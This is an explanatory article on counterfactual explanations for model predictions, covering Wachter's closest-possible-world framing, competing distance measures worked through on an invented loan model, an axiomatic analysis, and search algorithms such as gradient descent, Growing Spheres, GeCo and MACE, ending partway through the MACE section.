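# Counterfactual explanations for model predictions: finding the smallest change and accounting for what recipients believe they can change

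## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it is for

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's inputs that would have changed its prediction. In the usual example, a bank's software turns down a loan application, and the applicant learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gave this kind of explanation its name and standard form. A few years earlier, two researchers had used a similar idea to look for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Wachter and her co-authors wanted explanations that would work for any kind of input and that people with no technical training could use.

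Here, a model is a function that takes the values of features, such as income or card debt, and returns a prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the usual formal setup, in which each feature has a set of possible values, the feature space contains every combination of those values, and a classifier assigns one outcome to each combination. A loan applicant is a single point in this space, called the original point. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the model switches from refusal to approval. A counterfactual is an altered version of the original point that receives the desired prediction.

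An invented loan model makes these terms concrete. No lender uses it, and its numbers are round so that anyone can check the sums:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.20 × card debt + 0.10 × years in job − 1.6

Money is in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves applicants who score 0 or above. The applicant has an income of 30, savings of 2, card debt of 4 and one year in her job. Her score is 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the set of applicants who score exactly 0.

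The lender could print a formula this short on the refusal letter, but real models are rarely simple enough for that. Wachter and colleagues trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights. A student would learn nothing useful about her own grade from a list of those weights, but she might from a sentence about what would have changed her predicted grade.

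A counterfactual explanation has a fixed form. It says that the model returned score p because certain features had the values v₁, v₂, …, and that it would have returned p′ if those features had had the values v₁′, v₂′, … and all the others had stayed the same. For the invented applicant, one explanation is that her score was −0.6 with an income of £30,000, and that with £42,000 and everything else the same it would have been 0, which is enough. Many other explanations of this form are also true of her. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal one changes the values as little as possible and so describes a "closest possible world", a phrase they took from philosophy.

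### The closest possible world

Sentences such as "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" puzzled philosophers because the glass never dropped, so nothing that happened makes the sentence true. Most philosophers now work with, or argue against, an answer from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973) and slightly earlier work by Robert Stalnaker. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The sentence is true if the glass breaks in all the closest worlds in which it drops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this restriction lets us ignore worlds in which bubble wrap appears around the glass in mid-air, or a wizard has made it indestructible. Those worlds differ from ours by far more than a dropped glass.

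Lewis measured closeness by similarity, but it is hard to say which similarities matter. He first proposed using our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine replied with a case about Richard Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so overall similarity wrongly implies that there would have been no war. Lewis answered with a ranked list of criteria, the first of which was to avoid large violations of natural law, but critics soon found counterexamples to the list too. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), Lewis himself admitted that similarity was the weak point of his account.

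The dispute has never been settled, and it matters for how machine learning later used the idea. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, notes that philosophers usually take closeness to depend on how different respects of similarity are weighted, and asks which weights are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Michael Morreau's argument that there may be no good general way to set the weights. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining several people's rankings into one group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions all at once, and Morreau applies this result to respects of similarity.

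In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) apply Lewis's account to a model. They treat each point in the feature space as a world and measure similarity with a distance function, a formula that scores how large a change is. The closest world in which the applicant gets her loan is then the nearest point that the model approves. Asher, Paul and Russell prove that this geometric definition agrees with the logical one for suitable distance functions. Much of the metaphysics is no longer needed, since a table of incomes and debts contains no laws of nature to violate. But somebody still has to choose the weights, such as how many pounds of debt count for as much as a year in a job.

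Lewis's definition covers all the closest worlds, and there may be several, a detail that tends to be lost when the definition is adapted to model predictions. Ignatiev and colleagues show this with a toy classifier that has three yes-or-no features and returns "yes" if the first two are both present or the third is. A case with only the first feature gets "no". Adding either the second or the third feature flips the outcome, and each is a change of one feature. Under a strict reading, the counterfactual explanation is therefore "if the second or the third had been present". Most software returns a single point instead, partly because listing every tied point takes a lot of computation and can be impossible when a feature takes infinitely many values.

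Wachter and colleagues thought that several nearby counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one, and that which ones were useful would depend on things like whether a feature can change at all. Later researchers mostly kept the simpler half of their proposal, the search for the closest counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search for minimal edits as perhaps the dominant approach in explainable AI. This search balances distance from the original case against distance from the decision boundary.

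### Why the statement needs no causal knowledge

"If your income had been £42,000, you would have been approved" is a narrower claim than one about cause and effect in the applicant's life, though it sounds like one. Wachter and colleagues arrived at it through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition, arguing that if a person S would not believe p had q been false, then q explains S's belief. For example, if S trusts somebody more because that person is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on trustworthiness.

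Here the model takes the place of S. The invented lender's formula rewards years in a job. Long service may really be associated with repayment, or the lender may have trained its model on poor data. Either way, seven years in the job, with everything else the same, would have raised this applicant's score to 0. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by changing that one number and running the model again.

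In the tradition of causal modeling that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, you find out what would happen if a variable had another value by disconnecting it from whatever normally sets it, giving it the new value, and recomputing everything that depends on it. A counterfactual explanation uses the first two steps but recomputes only the prediction. An explanation that raises income, for example, leaves savings and debt unchanged.

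Wachter and colleagues call this assumption of independence naive but defend it, because an accurate causal model of even three medical features (they mention number of pregnancies, age and body mass index) is very hard to build and harder still to explain to a lay audience. The assumption is also sensible for one important use, checking a file for mistakes. Someone doing this can treat the entries separately, since a typing error in the income field doesn't affect the debt field. The defence is weaker for someone who wants to change her actual income.

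### Understanding, contesting and acting

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" names three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand why the decision went as it did, to contest it, or to find out what would have to change for a better result next time.

In Asher and colleagues' account, understanding starts from a surprise. A woman earning €50,000 expected to get a loan but was refused. If she is told that an income of €100,000 would have been enough, she can correct her belief about what the bank requires. This explanation is partial because it leaves out the other features that contributed to the result. It is also local, so someone with the same salary at the start of a promising career may need a different explanation from a retiree on a fixed income.

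Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. A lender may hold thousands of items of data about an applicant, and Wachter and colleagues point out that it has no legal obligation to tell her which of them affected the decision. If a counterfactual explanation mentions income, she can check the income entry first.

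In 2017 they thought the GDPR offered little help with any of the three aims, and that the right of access in Article 15 required only a general overview of how a system works. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since gone further, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the court's press release, it ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That comes close to a counterfactual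 explanation, although the wording "could be appropriate" does not require one.

Most of the later research pursued the third purpose, acting, which is easy to confuse with the more demanding goal of recourse. Recourse is a course of action by which a person can obtain a better decision from the model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations, which answer "what profile would have led to receiving the loan?", from recommendations, which answer "what actions would have led me to develop this profile?" An explanation requires knowing only how the model turns inputs into predictions, while a recommendation also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another in the world. The vast majority of the more than 50 technical papers tabulated in the survey produced explanations. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) likewise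 notes that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

Suppose the invented applicant takes the sentence about £42,000 as advice and moves to a new employer who pays exactly that. Her years in the job fall from 1 to 0, her new score is −0.1, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed £44,000. The explanation was correct because it held her years in the job constant, but she could not keep them constant when she changed employers.

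Some true counterfactuals name something the recipient can't change. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) compare two explanations that a rejected job applicant might receive. One is that she would have reached the interview with one more internship, and the other is that she would have reached it if she had been three years younger. She can look for an internship, but the explanation about age is useless as advice, though it may be just what she needs for a complaint. Huang and Grote describe recourse as concerning a future decision and contesting as concerning a past one, and they doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both.

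### Four ways to close the gap

The invented applicant needs 0.6 more points. Four changes to a single feature would each supply them:

| Feature | Now | Needed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £42,000 | 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 |
| Savings | £2,000 | £8,000 | 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 |
| Card debt | £4,000 | £1,000 | 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 |
| Years in job | 1 | 7 | 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 |

Combined changes also work. An income of £36,000 with savings of £5,000 brings her score to 0, as do endless other combinations. But the four single changes are enough to show the difficulty. Each gives a true sentence in Wachter's form and puts her exactly on the decision boundary, so the model provides no basis for preferring one over another.

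People might well have reasons to disagree about which of the four changes is the smallest. An applicant who expects a promotion may feel that the extra £12,000 is nearly hers already, while her sister, who has watched her fail to save for years, would rank the £6,000 of savings last. A loan officer could see the card debt as the obvious place to start. Wachter and colleagues left the choice of distance function to later work and said it would have to account for the preferences of the people who receive the explanations.

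## How to measure the size of a change

Ranking the invented applicant's four options requires a distance function, which must specify how to compare pounds with years and how to treat changes to several features at once.

The simplest distance adds up the changes in the units the lender records. Raising the applicant's income by £12,000 counts as 12, raising her savings by £6,000 counts as 6, paying off £3,000 of card debt counts as 3, and staying six more years in her job counts as 6. Paying off card debt is the smallest change, so the closest possible world is the one in which she owes £1,000. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of pounds, the same rise in income would count as 1.2 and become the smallest of the four changes, even though the applicant and the model's decisions would be the same.

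### Dividing by the typical spread

Wachter and colleagues get rid of the units by dividing each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the original point, x′ is the counterfactual, and k runs over the features. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. If five applicants have card debts of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 thousand pounds, the median is 4, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 16, and the median of those distances is 1. The MAD would still be 1 if the last person owed £200,000. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, is 6.7 for the original five debts, almost entirely because of the largest one. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly for this resistance to outliers.

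Suppose that across all the lender's applicants the MADs are 8 for income, 3 for savings, 1 for card debt and 5 for years in the job. Dividing each change by its MAD gives 12/8 = 1.5 for income, 6/3 = 2 for savings, 3/1 = 3 for card debt and 6/5 = 1.2 for years in the job. Six more years in the job is now the smallest change, and paying off card debt has gone from the smallest to the largest. Recording income in other units no longer matters, because the change and the MAD are multiplied by the same factor. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, calls this distance scale-free only "in some limited sense", since multiplying a feature by a constant leaves the distance unchanged, but recording the logarithm of income could change it.

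Other researchers divide each change by the range, the largest value minus the smallest. Suppose the applicants' incomes and savings each span £100,000, their card debts span £20,000 and their time in a job spans 40 years. Changing savings then counts as the smallest change. One applicant with unusually large savings could cause this, because the range depends on only two people.

| Distance | Income +£12,000 | Savings +£6,000 | Card debt −£3,000 | Job +6 years | Smallest |
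|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 12 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Card debt |
| Raw units, income in £10,000s | 1.2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Income |
| Divided by MAD | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Years in job |
| Divided by range | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Savings |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Four-way tie |

So each of the four options is the closest counterfactual under one of these distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that researchers use a wide variety of distances and that the choice significantly affects results. But Wachter's version is still used, for example in *GradCFA* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks that divides absolute changes by the MAD.

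### Absolute, squared and counted changes

Wachter's formula adds up absolute changes, a measure called the L1 norm or Manhattan distance. Squaring each scaled change before adding, as in the squared Euclidean distance (squared L2 norm), produces very different advice.

When the distance uses absolute values, the tenth step in a feature adds as much distance as the first. For the invented applicant, one MAD of extra years in the job adds 0.50 to her score. One MAD of income adds 0.40, one of savings 0.30 and one of debt repayment 0.20. The smallest change that raises her score by 0.6 points therefore increases only her years in the job.

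When changes are squared, a tenth of a MAD adds only 0.01 to the distance, while a whole MAD adds 1. The total is therefore smallest when every feature changes a little, in proportion to how much one MAD of it changes the score. The closest counterfactual raises her income by £3,560 and her savings by £1,000, cuts her card debt by £220, and adds 2.78 years in the job. Its squared distance is 0.67, compared with 1.44 for six extra years in the job alone. If absolute changes are summed instead, the order reverses, with 1.56 for the combined change and 1.2 for the six years alone.

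Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that change few features because people find them easier to understand. They tried the absolute distance on a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight features. Of the three explanations they print, two change only the patient's insulin level, and the third changes insulin and glucose. The absolute distance tends to keep the number of changed features small but doesn't guarantee it. If the decision boundary curves, the closest point can still differ from the original in several features.

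Counting the changed features, the L0 norm, targets sparsity directly, but it takes no account of size. An income of £42,000 and an income of £420,000 both count as one change. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, therefore define a mixture:

d = α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞

In this formula, δ is the list of scaled changes, ‖δ‖₀ is how many of them are not zero, ‖δ‖₁ is their sum, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them. Whoever runs the search sets the weights α, β and γ. Using only the last term as the distance would spread the change even more evenly than a sum of squares does. With MAD scaling, it would move all four of the applicant's features by 0.43 MADs each.

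Schleich and Zhang (2021) tested these weights with GeCo, a system that produces counterfactuals quickly, on data about credit card defaults in Taiwan and incomes from the 1994 US census. When they used only the sum of absolute changes, GeCo altered an average of 1.27 features in the credit data. When they gave half the weight to the count of changed features, every explanation in both datasets altered exactly one feature, though that change could be larger than several smaller ones combined. They advise including the count only when the aim is to limit how many features change. Adding the largest-change term made no significant difference.

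### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the entrance exam (LSAT). For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, which is average. Two of the students were above average, so for them the changes had to lower the score.

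The researchers first measured distance by squaring changes in raw units. In the data, 0 stands for white and 1 for black, but the search treated race like any other number. The counterfactuals for three white students had race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, and those for the two black students had −0.3 and −0.4. GPA moved by at most 0.2 and LSAT by at most 0.1, so most of the change was in race, which took meaningless values. Limiting race to the interval from 0 to 1 would still have allowed the 0.3. Instead, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result.

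The table gives GPA and LSAT after clamping. In every one of these counterfactuals the student is white.

| Student | Predicted score | Original GPA, LSAT | Squared, raw units | Squared, scaled | Absolute, divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (black) | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
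| 4 (black) | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Clamping fixed the race values but exposed the problem with units. GPA usually runs from 0 to 4, yet one student's counterfactual has a GPA of −1.6 and another's has 8.4. Large changes in GPA added little to the distance because GPA values are small compared with exam scores. Scaling by the standard deviation brought every GPA back to within 0.2 of its original value. (The printed formula divides squared changes by the standard deviation instead of the usual variance.) Under the MAD-scaled absolute distance, GPA stayed the same and only the exam score changed, along with race for two students.

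Those two were the black students. Student 3's explanation is that she would have had an average predicted score if she had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5. This is evidence that the network's prediction for her depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring that a network doesn't use race because an explanation leaves it out. The white students' explanations never mention race, even though the same network scored them. Race appears only in the black students' explanations because of clamping, since the white students' race values also changed in the earlier runs.

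### Features that are not plain numbers

Race also causes a problem in Wachter's formula. When a feature has two possible values, more than half the people in a dataset normally share one of them. That value is the median, so most people's distance from it is zero, the MAD is zero, and the formula divides by zero. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) calls the MAD inappropriate for binary features for this reason. Numeric features can cause the same problem. If most of the lender's applicants had no card debt, the MAD of card debt would also be zero. DiCE, an open-source program for generating counterfactuals, has a function for such cases that, according to its documentation, "returns a practical value instead".

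Russell, a co-author of Wachter's 2017 paper, replaces the median absolute deviation (MAD) of a binary feature with the feature's standard deviation times a constant meant to make the two comparable. He gives the constant as Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 1.48, but Φ⁻¹(3/4), the point below which three quarters of a standard bell curve lies, is about 0.67, and 1.48 is its reciprocal. The constant should be 0.67, because the MAD of bell-shaped data is about 0.67 standard deviations.

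A slip like this can change which explanation someone gets. Suppose the lender also recorded whether applicants own their homes, and about half do, so the standard deviation is 0.5. With the constant 0.67, switching from renting to owning has a size of about 3.0, twice that of the £12,000 rise in income. With 1.48, its size is 1.35, which is smaller than that of the rise in income.

Some features combine numbers and categories. Russell worked with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which one feature gives the months since a person's most recent missed payment. The same feature uses −7 for people to whom the question doesn't apply, −8 for people with no usable records, and −9 for people with no credit file. Subtraction would treat the difference between −7 and −8 as one month. Russell therefore splits the feature into a number and a set of yes-or-no indicators, and gives each its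 own weight when measuring the size of a change.

Gower's distance is a popular measure that avoids the MAD. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts each changed category as 1, and averages the results. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives half the weight to Gower's distance and half to the share of features changed. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses Gower's distance to judge whether the counterfactuals that language models propose are as small as possible. The measure never divides by zero as long as every numerical feature varies, but it weights category changes very heavily. Becoming a homeowner counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest, a difference of £100,000 for the invented lender.

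Gower's distance also treats all changes of category as equal, so a nurse is as far from a paramedic as from a fisherman. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) instead estimates these distances from the data. Two occupations count as close if the people in them have similar distributions of other features, such as age or working hours. For ordered categories, Karimi and colleagues divide the number of steps by the total number available. Each step up in education then counts as the same distance, whether it means finishing school or completing a doctorate.

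### Correlation, starting point and direction

All the distances so far price each feature without looking at the others. If income and years in a job tend to rise together, though, an applicant who has more of both may look more ordinary than one who has more of only one. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(x, x′) = √((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x))

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If two features have a correlation of 0.6 and each is measured in standard deviations, raising one of them by 1 is a change of size 1.25. Raising both by 1 is a smaller change, of size 1.12, and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 is a larger change, of size 2.24.

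*Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to credit approval, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) adds a separate weight for each feature. Both produce counterfactuals that better fit the patterns in the data. But correlation describes how people differ, which may be a poor guide to what happens when one person acts. If the invented applicant moves to a better-paying employer, her income rises and her years in the job fall. When those features are positively correlated, the Mahalanobis distance counts this as a very large change, although it may be the quickest way for her to get a raise.

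In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) also points out that the common distances depend only on how far a feature moves, not on where it starts. Suppose two people, one earning $8,000 a month and the other $1,200, are both told they need another $700 a month. The distance is the same, but the raise is 9% for the first and 58% for the second. Ustun, Spangher and Liu proposed measuring the change in percentiles, so that its size is the share of the population a person has to overtake. That helps when many people earn between $1,200 and $1,900, but if few do, the poorer person overtakes almost nobody and her raise counts as a small change.

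Beretta's other complaint is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and using percentiles doesn't fix this. Saving £6,000 counts as the same size of change as spending £6,000, though saving is usually harder. For the invented lender the symmetry is harmless, because the closest counterfactual never moves a feature in the direction that lowers the score. It matters more when a change in either direction could raise the score, as with opening or closing a credit card account.

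### Properties that cannot hold together

Another approach is to write down what a good explanation should be like and work out what follows. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, do this for explainers, meaning procedures that take a model and a case and return a set of explanations. They assume that every feature has finitely many values, so incomes would have to come in bands. They state nine desirable properties, or axioms:

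| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same outcome get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation names only values that the case already has |
| Coreness | It names only values shared by every case with that outcome |
| Sceptical Validity | Every case that differs from the original in exactly the named values has another outcome |
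| Novelty | An explanation names only values that the case does not have |
| Weak Validity | Putting the named values into the case changes its outcome |
| Strong Validity | Every case with the named values has an outcome different from the original's |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can combine Success with any of the following:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
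- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts are nearly matters of definition. Feasibility and Weak Validity are incompatible because putting back values that the case already has can't change its outcome. The conflict between Novelty and Strong Validity is less obvious. For example, if a lender approves only people who have exactly one of a mortgage and a car loan, an applicant with neither could get approval by adding either one. But neither loan guarantees approval, because the lender refuses people who have both. An explainer that could return only new values that guarantee approval would therefore have to return nothing.

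The last conflict on the list means that a lender cannot always send the same letter to every refused applicant if the letter may name only values that none of them has, because under some models every possible value already belongs to at least one refused applicant.

Success appears in all seven conflicts because an explainer that never returned anything would satisfy the other eight axioms. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that these are the only conflicts. Except where one axiom implies another, as Strong Validity implies Weak Validity, at least one explainer satisfies each remaining combination.

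The axioms separate counterfactual explanations into five types, and every explainer that minimises a distance produces the same type, whichever distance it uses. Such explainers satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, so they cannot satisfy Strong Validity. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a model chooses an outing for a friend. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema because the friend likes reading, and it would have picked the mountains if she had liked skiing. That counterfactual is correct for this friend on this day, but on a mild day the same model picks the cinema for someone who likes skiing.

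A better distance function therefore can't turn a counterfactual into a general rule about who gets approved. The axioms don't help choose the distance either, because none of them concerns the size of a change.

### What each scale assumes

Wachter and colleagues offered the median absolute deviation (MAD) only as a sensible first choice. They reasoned that if a feature varies widely in the data, a counterfactual can vary it too and still count as close. This uses differences between people as a guide to how far one person can move. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a page in its documentation, makes this assumption explicit by treating one divided by the MAD as the difficulty of changing a feature.

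The page then calculates those difficulties for census data, where age and weekly working hours are numbers and everything else is a category. Age comes out about seven times as hard to change as any category, and working hours about three times as hard as age. The page says this "may sound odd", since nobody can change their age, and explains that ages vary more than working hours. The figures also contradict the page's opening example, in which education is harder to change than working hours. Education is a category, so by default the program treats working hours as about twenty times as hard to change as education.

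Setting the weights for age and working hours to 1 by hand did not solve the problem. DiCE first rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, and with equal weights most of the counterfactuals changed age and working hours to their extremes in this data (17 or 90 years, and 1 or 99 hours).

Dividing by the MAD makes a feature look easier to change if it varies widely between people. This is why age looks easier to change than working hours, and why six more years in the job came out as the invented applicant's smallest change. The lender's applicants include both new and long-serving employees, so the MAD for years in the job is large, but she can gain six years only by waiting six years. Dividing by the range made extra savings the smallest change because somebody else's £100,000 in the bank widened the range. Leaving the features unscaled also involves an assumption, that £1,000 of card debt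 is exactly as hard to shift as one year in a job.

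## How to search for the closest counterfactual

Once someone has chosen a distance, finding the closest counterfactual is a computational problem. For the invented lender, it takes one division. The applicant needs 0.6 points, and the most efficient feature to change is years in the job, where one MAD adds 0.5 points. Dividing 0.6 by 0.5 gives a MAD-scaled absolute distance of 1.2 MADs, or six more years. This works because an extra year always adds the same amount, whatever her income or debt. In a neural network, or a model built from hundreds of decision trees, the effect of an extra year can depend on every other feature, and the closest counterfactual may lie in any direction.

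### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a single formula:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered point, y′ is the score the applicant wants, and d is the distance from the original point x. The first part of the formula grows as f(x′) moves away from y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ is the weight on the first part. If x′ misses the target score by any amount, raising λ makes the total as large as you like, so only points that hit the target exactly have a finite maximum, and the solution is the closest of those points.

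A computer can't raise λ to infinity, so in practice the search is a loop:

1. Pick a random starting point for x′ and a modest value of λ.
2. Work out the gradient, which is the direction in which the total rises fastest, and take a small step the opposite way. Repeat until the total stops falling.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and carry on.
4. Do the same from other random starting points and keep the best result.

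This search is much like training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input data instead of the network's weights. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training method, and found that any method able to train the model seemed to work equally well. The search uses random starts because it can get stuck in local minima, points from which every small step makes the total worse even though a better point lies farther away. Different starts can end in different minima, which Wachter and colleagues suggest offering to the recipient as alternative explanations.

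The search for the invented applicant uses a target score of 0, the MAD-scaled absolute distance and λ = 10. From her original point, the first steps change all four features, because with a shortfall of 0.6 every helpful change justifies its distance. As the shortfall shrinks, the less efficient changes no longer do. The steps begin to undo the debt repayment once the shortfall is below 0.25, the extra savings below 0.17, and the extra income below 0.125. At the end, the only remaining change is 5 more years in her job, and her score is −0.1.

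If her years in the job increase by u MADs, her new score is 0.5u − 0.6 and the total is λ(0.5u − 0.6)² + u. This total is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.5u − 0.6 = −1/λ. The search therefore stops 1/λ short of the decision boundary.

| λ | Extra years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 5.9 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.99 | −0.001 |

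When λ is below about 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6), even the first step adds more distance than it takes off the penalty, so the search leaves her where she started. As λ rises above that, she gets closer to approval, but the lender would still refuse her in every row of the table, because the squared penalty flattens out near the target while each further step adds as much distance as the one before. The size of the shortfall depends on the model and the distance measure.

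A miss of 0.01 hardly mattered in Wachter's law-school experiment, because the target was an average predicted grade. But a loan decision has a threshold, so it would be false to tell an applicant that 5.9 more years would lead to approval. The simplest safeguard is to run the model on the result before reporting it. Another is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.02 and λ = 100, the search stops at a score of 0.01, after 6.1 extra years. This is five weeks longer than necessary, but the applicant would be approved.

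Relying on gradients also limits which models the method can explain. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) point out in *NICE* that the best models for tabular data are often tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Categorical features are also difficult to handle. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each value of race, but covering every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 runs.

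### Trying points and keeping the best

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, assume that the person seeking an explanation has no data and knows nothing about the model, but can run it. Their algorithm, Growing Spheres, samples random points from a small ball around the original point. If any of them get the other prediction, the algorithm halves the ball's radius and samples again. Once none do, it samples from thin shells farther and farther out until it finds a point with the other prediction.

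A random point differs from the original in every feature, which makes it a poor explanation. The algorithm therefore resets the feature that changed least to its original value, reruns the model, and moves on to the next smallest change until the prediction reverts. It returns the last version that kept the new prediction. Laugel and colleagues tried this on a model that uses 58 features to predict whether a news article will be popular, drawing 10,000 points at a time. For one unpopular article, the explanation changed only two features. The minimum number of shares among the articles it linked to had to rise by 2,016, and a measure of keyword popularity by 913.

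For the invented applicant, the clean-up would undo none of the four changes. With features scaled by their MADs, the shells first meet the decision boundary at the combined change that minimises the squared distance. That point is so close to the boundary that undoing even the smallest change, the £220 cut in card debt, loses the approval, so the clean-up stops at once. The news model was a random forest, a common type of tree ensemble. Many small changes cross no threshold in a forest, which is probably why the algorithm could undo so many of them.

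Growing Spheres works only with numerical features. It also can't guarantee that its answer is the closest, because all 10,000 draws from a shell may miss a small region of approved points. This becomes more likely as the number of features grows.

Schleich and Zhang's GeCo is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. Unlike Growing Spheres, it begins with changes to one feature and adds more only if they help. Features that belong together, such as postcode and city, count as one. The first generation contains 20 altered copies of the original point for each feature. GeCo samples the new values from a dataset, drawing common values more often than rare ones. It then ranks the candidates by score, lowest first. If a candidate gets the desired prediction, its score is its distance from the original, which is at most 1. Otherwise, its score is that distance plus 1, plus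 a penalty for how far the model's output is from the desired prediction. This ensures that candidates with the desired prediction rank above all the others.

GeCo keeps the best 100 candidates. In each new generation, it changes one more feature in these candidates and also combines pairs of them, for instance by giving a new candidate the income from one and the savings from another. It stops when the top five candidates all get the desired prediction and none of them came from the latest generation. On the credit card default data, the search took an average of 4.2 generations and about 18,000 candidates.

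GeCo has no guarantee either, so Schleich and Zhang tested it on artificial models whose closest counterfactuals they knew. Each model approved only cases that met all of its conditions, of which there were up to 12. GeCo found a valid counterfactual for all 100 cases under every model, at distances close to the smallest possible. They also compared it with DiCE on a neural network that predicts income from census data. On average, DiCE was 15.5 times faster, but its counterfactuals were 4.4 times as far from the original and changed 5.3 features.

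### Proving that nothing is closer

To rule out a closer counterfactual, a program has to check the whole region around the original point instead of sampling from it. Karimi and colleagues do this in MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations) by translating the model into a logical formula. A decision tree becomes a list of its paths, and a small neural network becomes a set of equations, with at least one for each neuron. MACE adds a limit on the distance from the original point and passes everything to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

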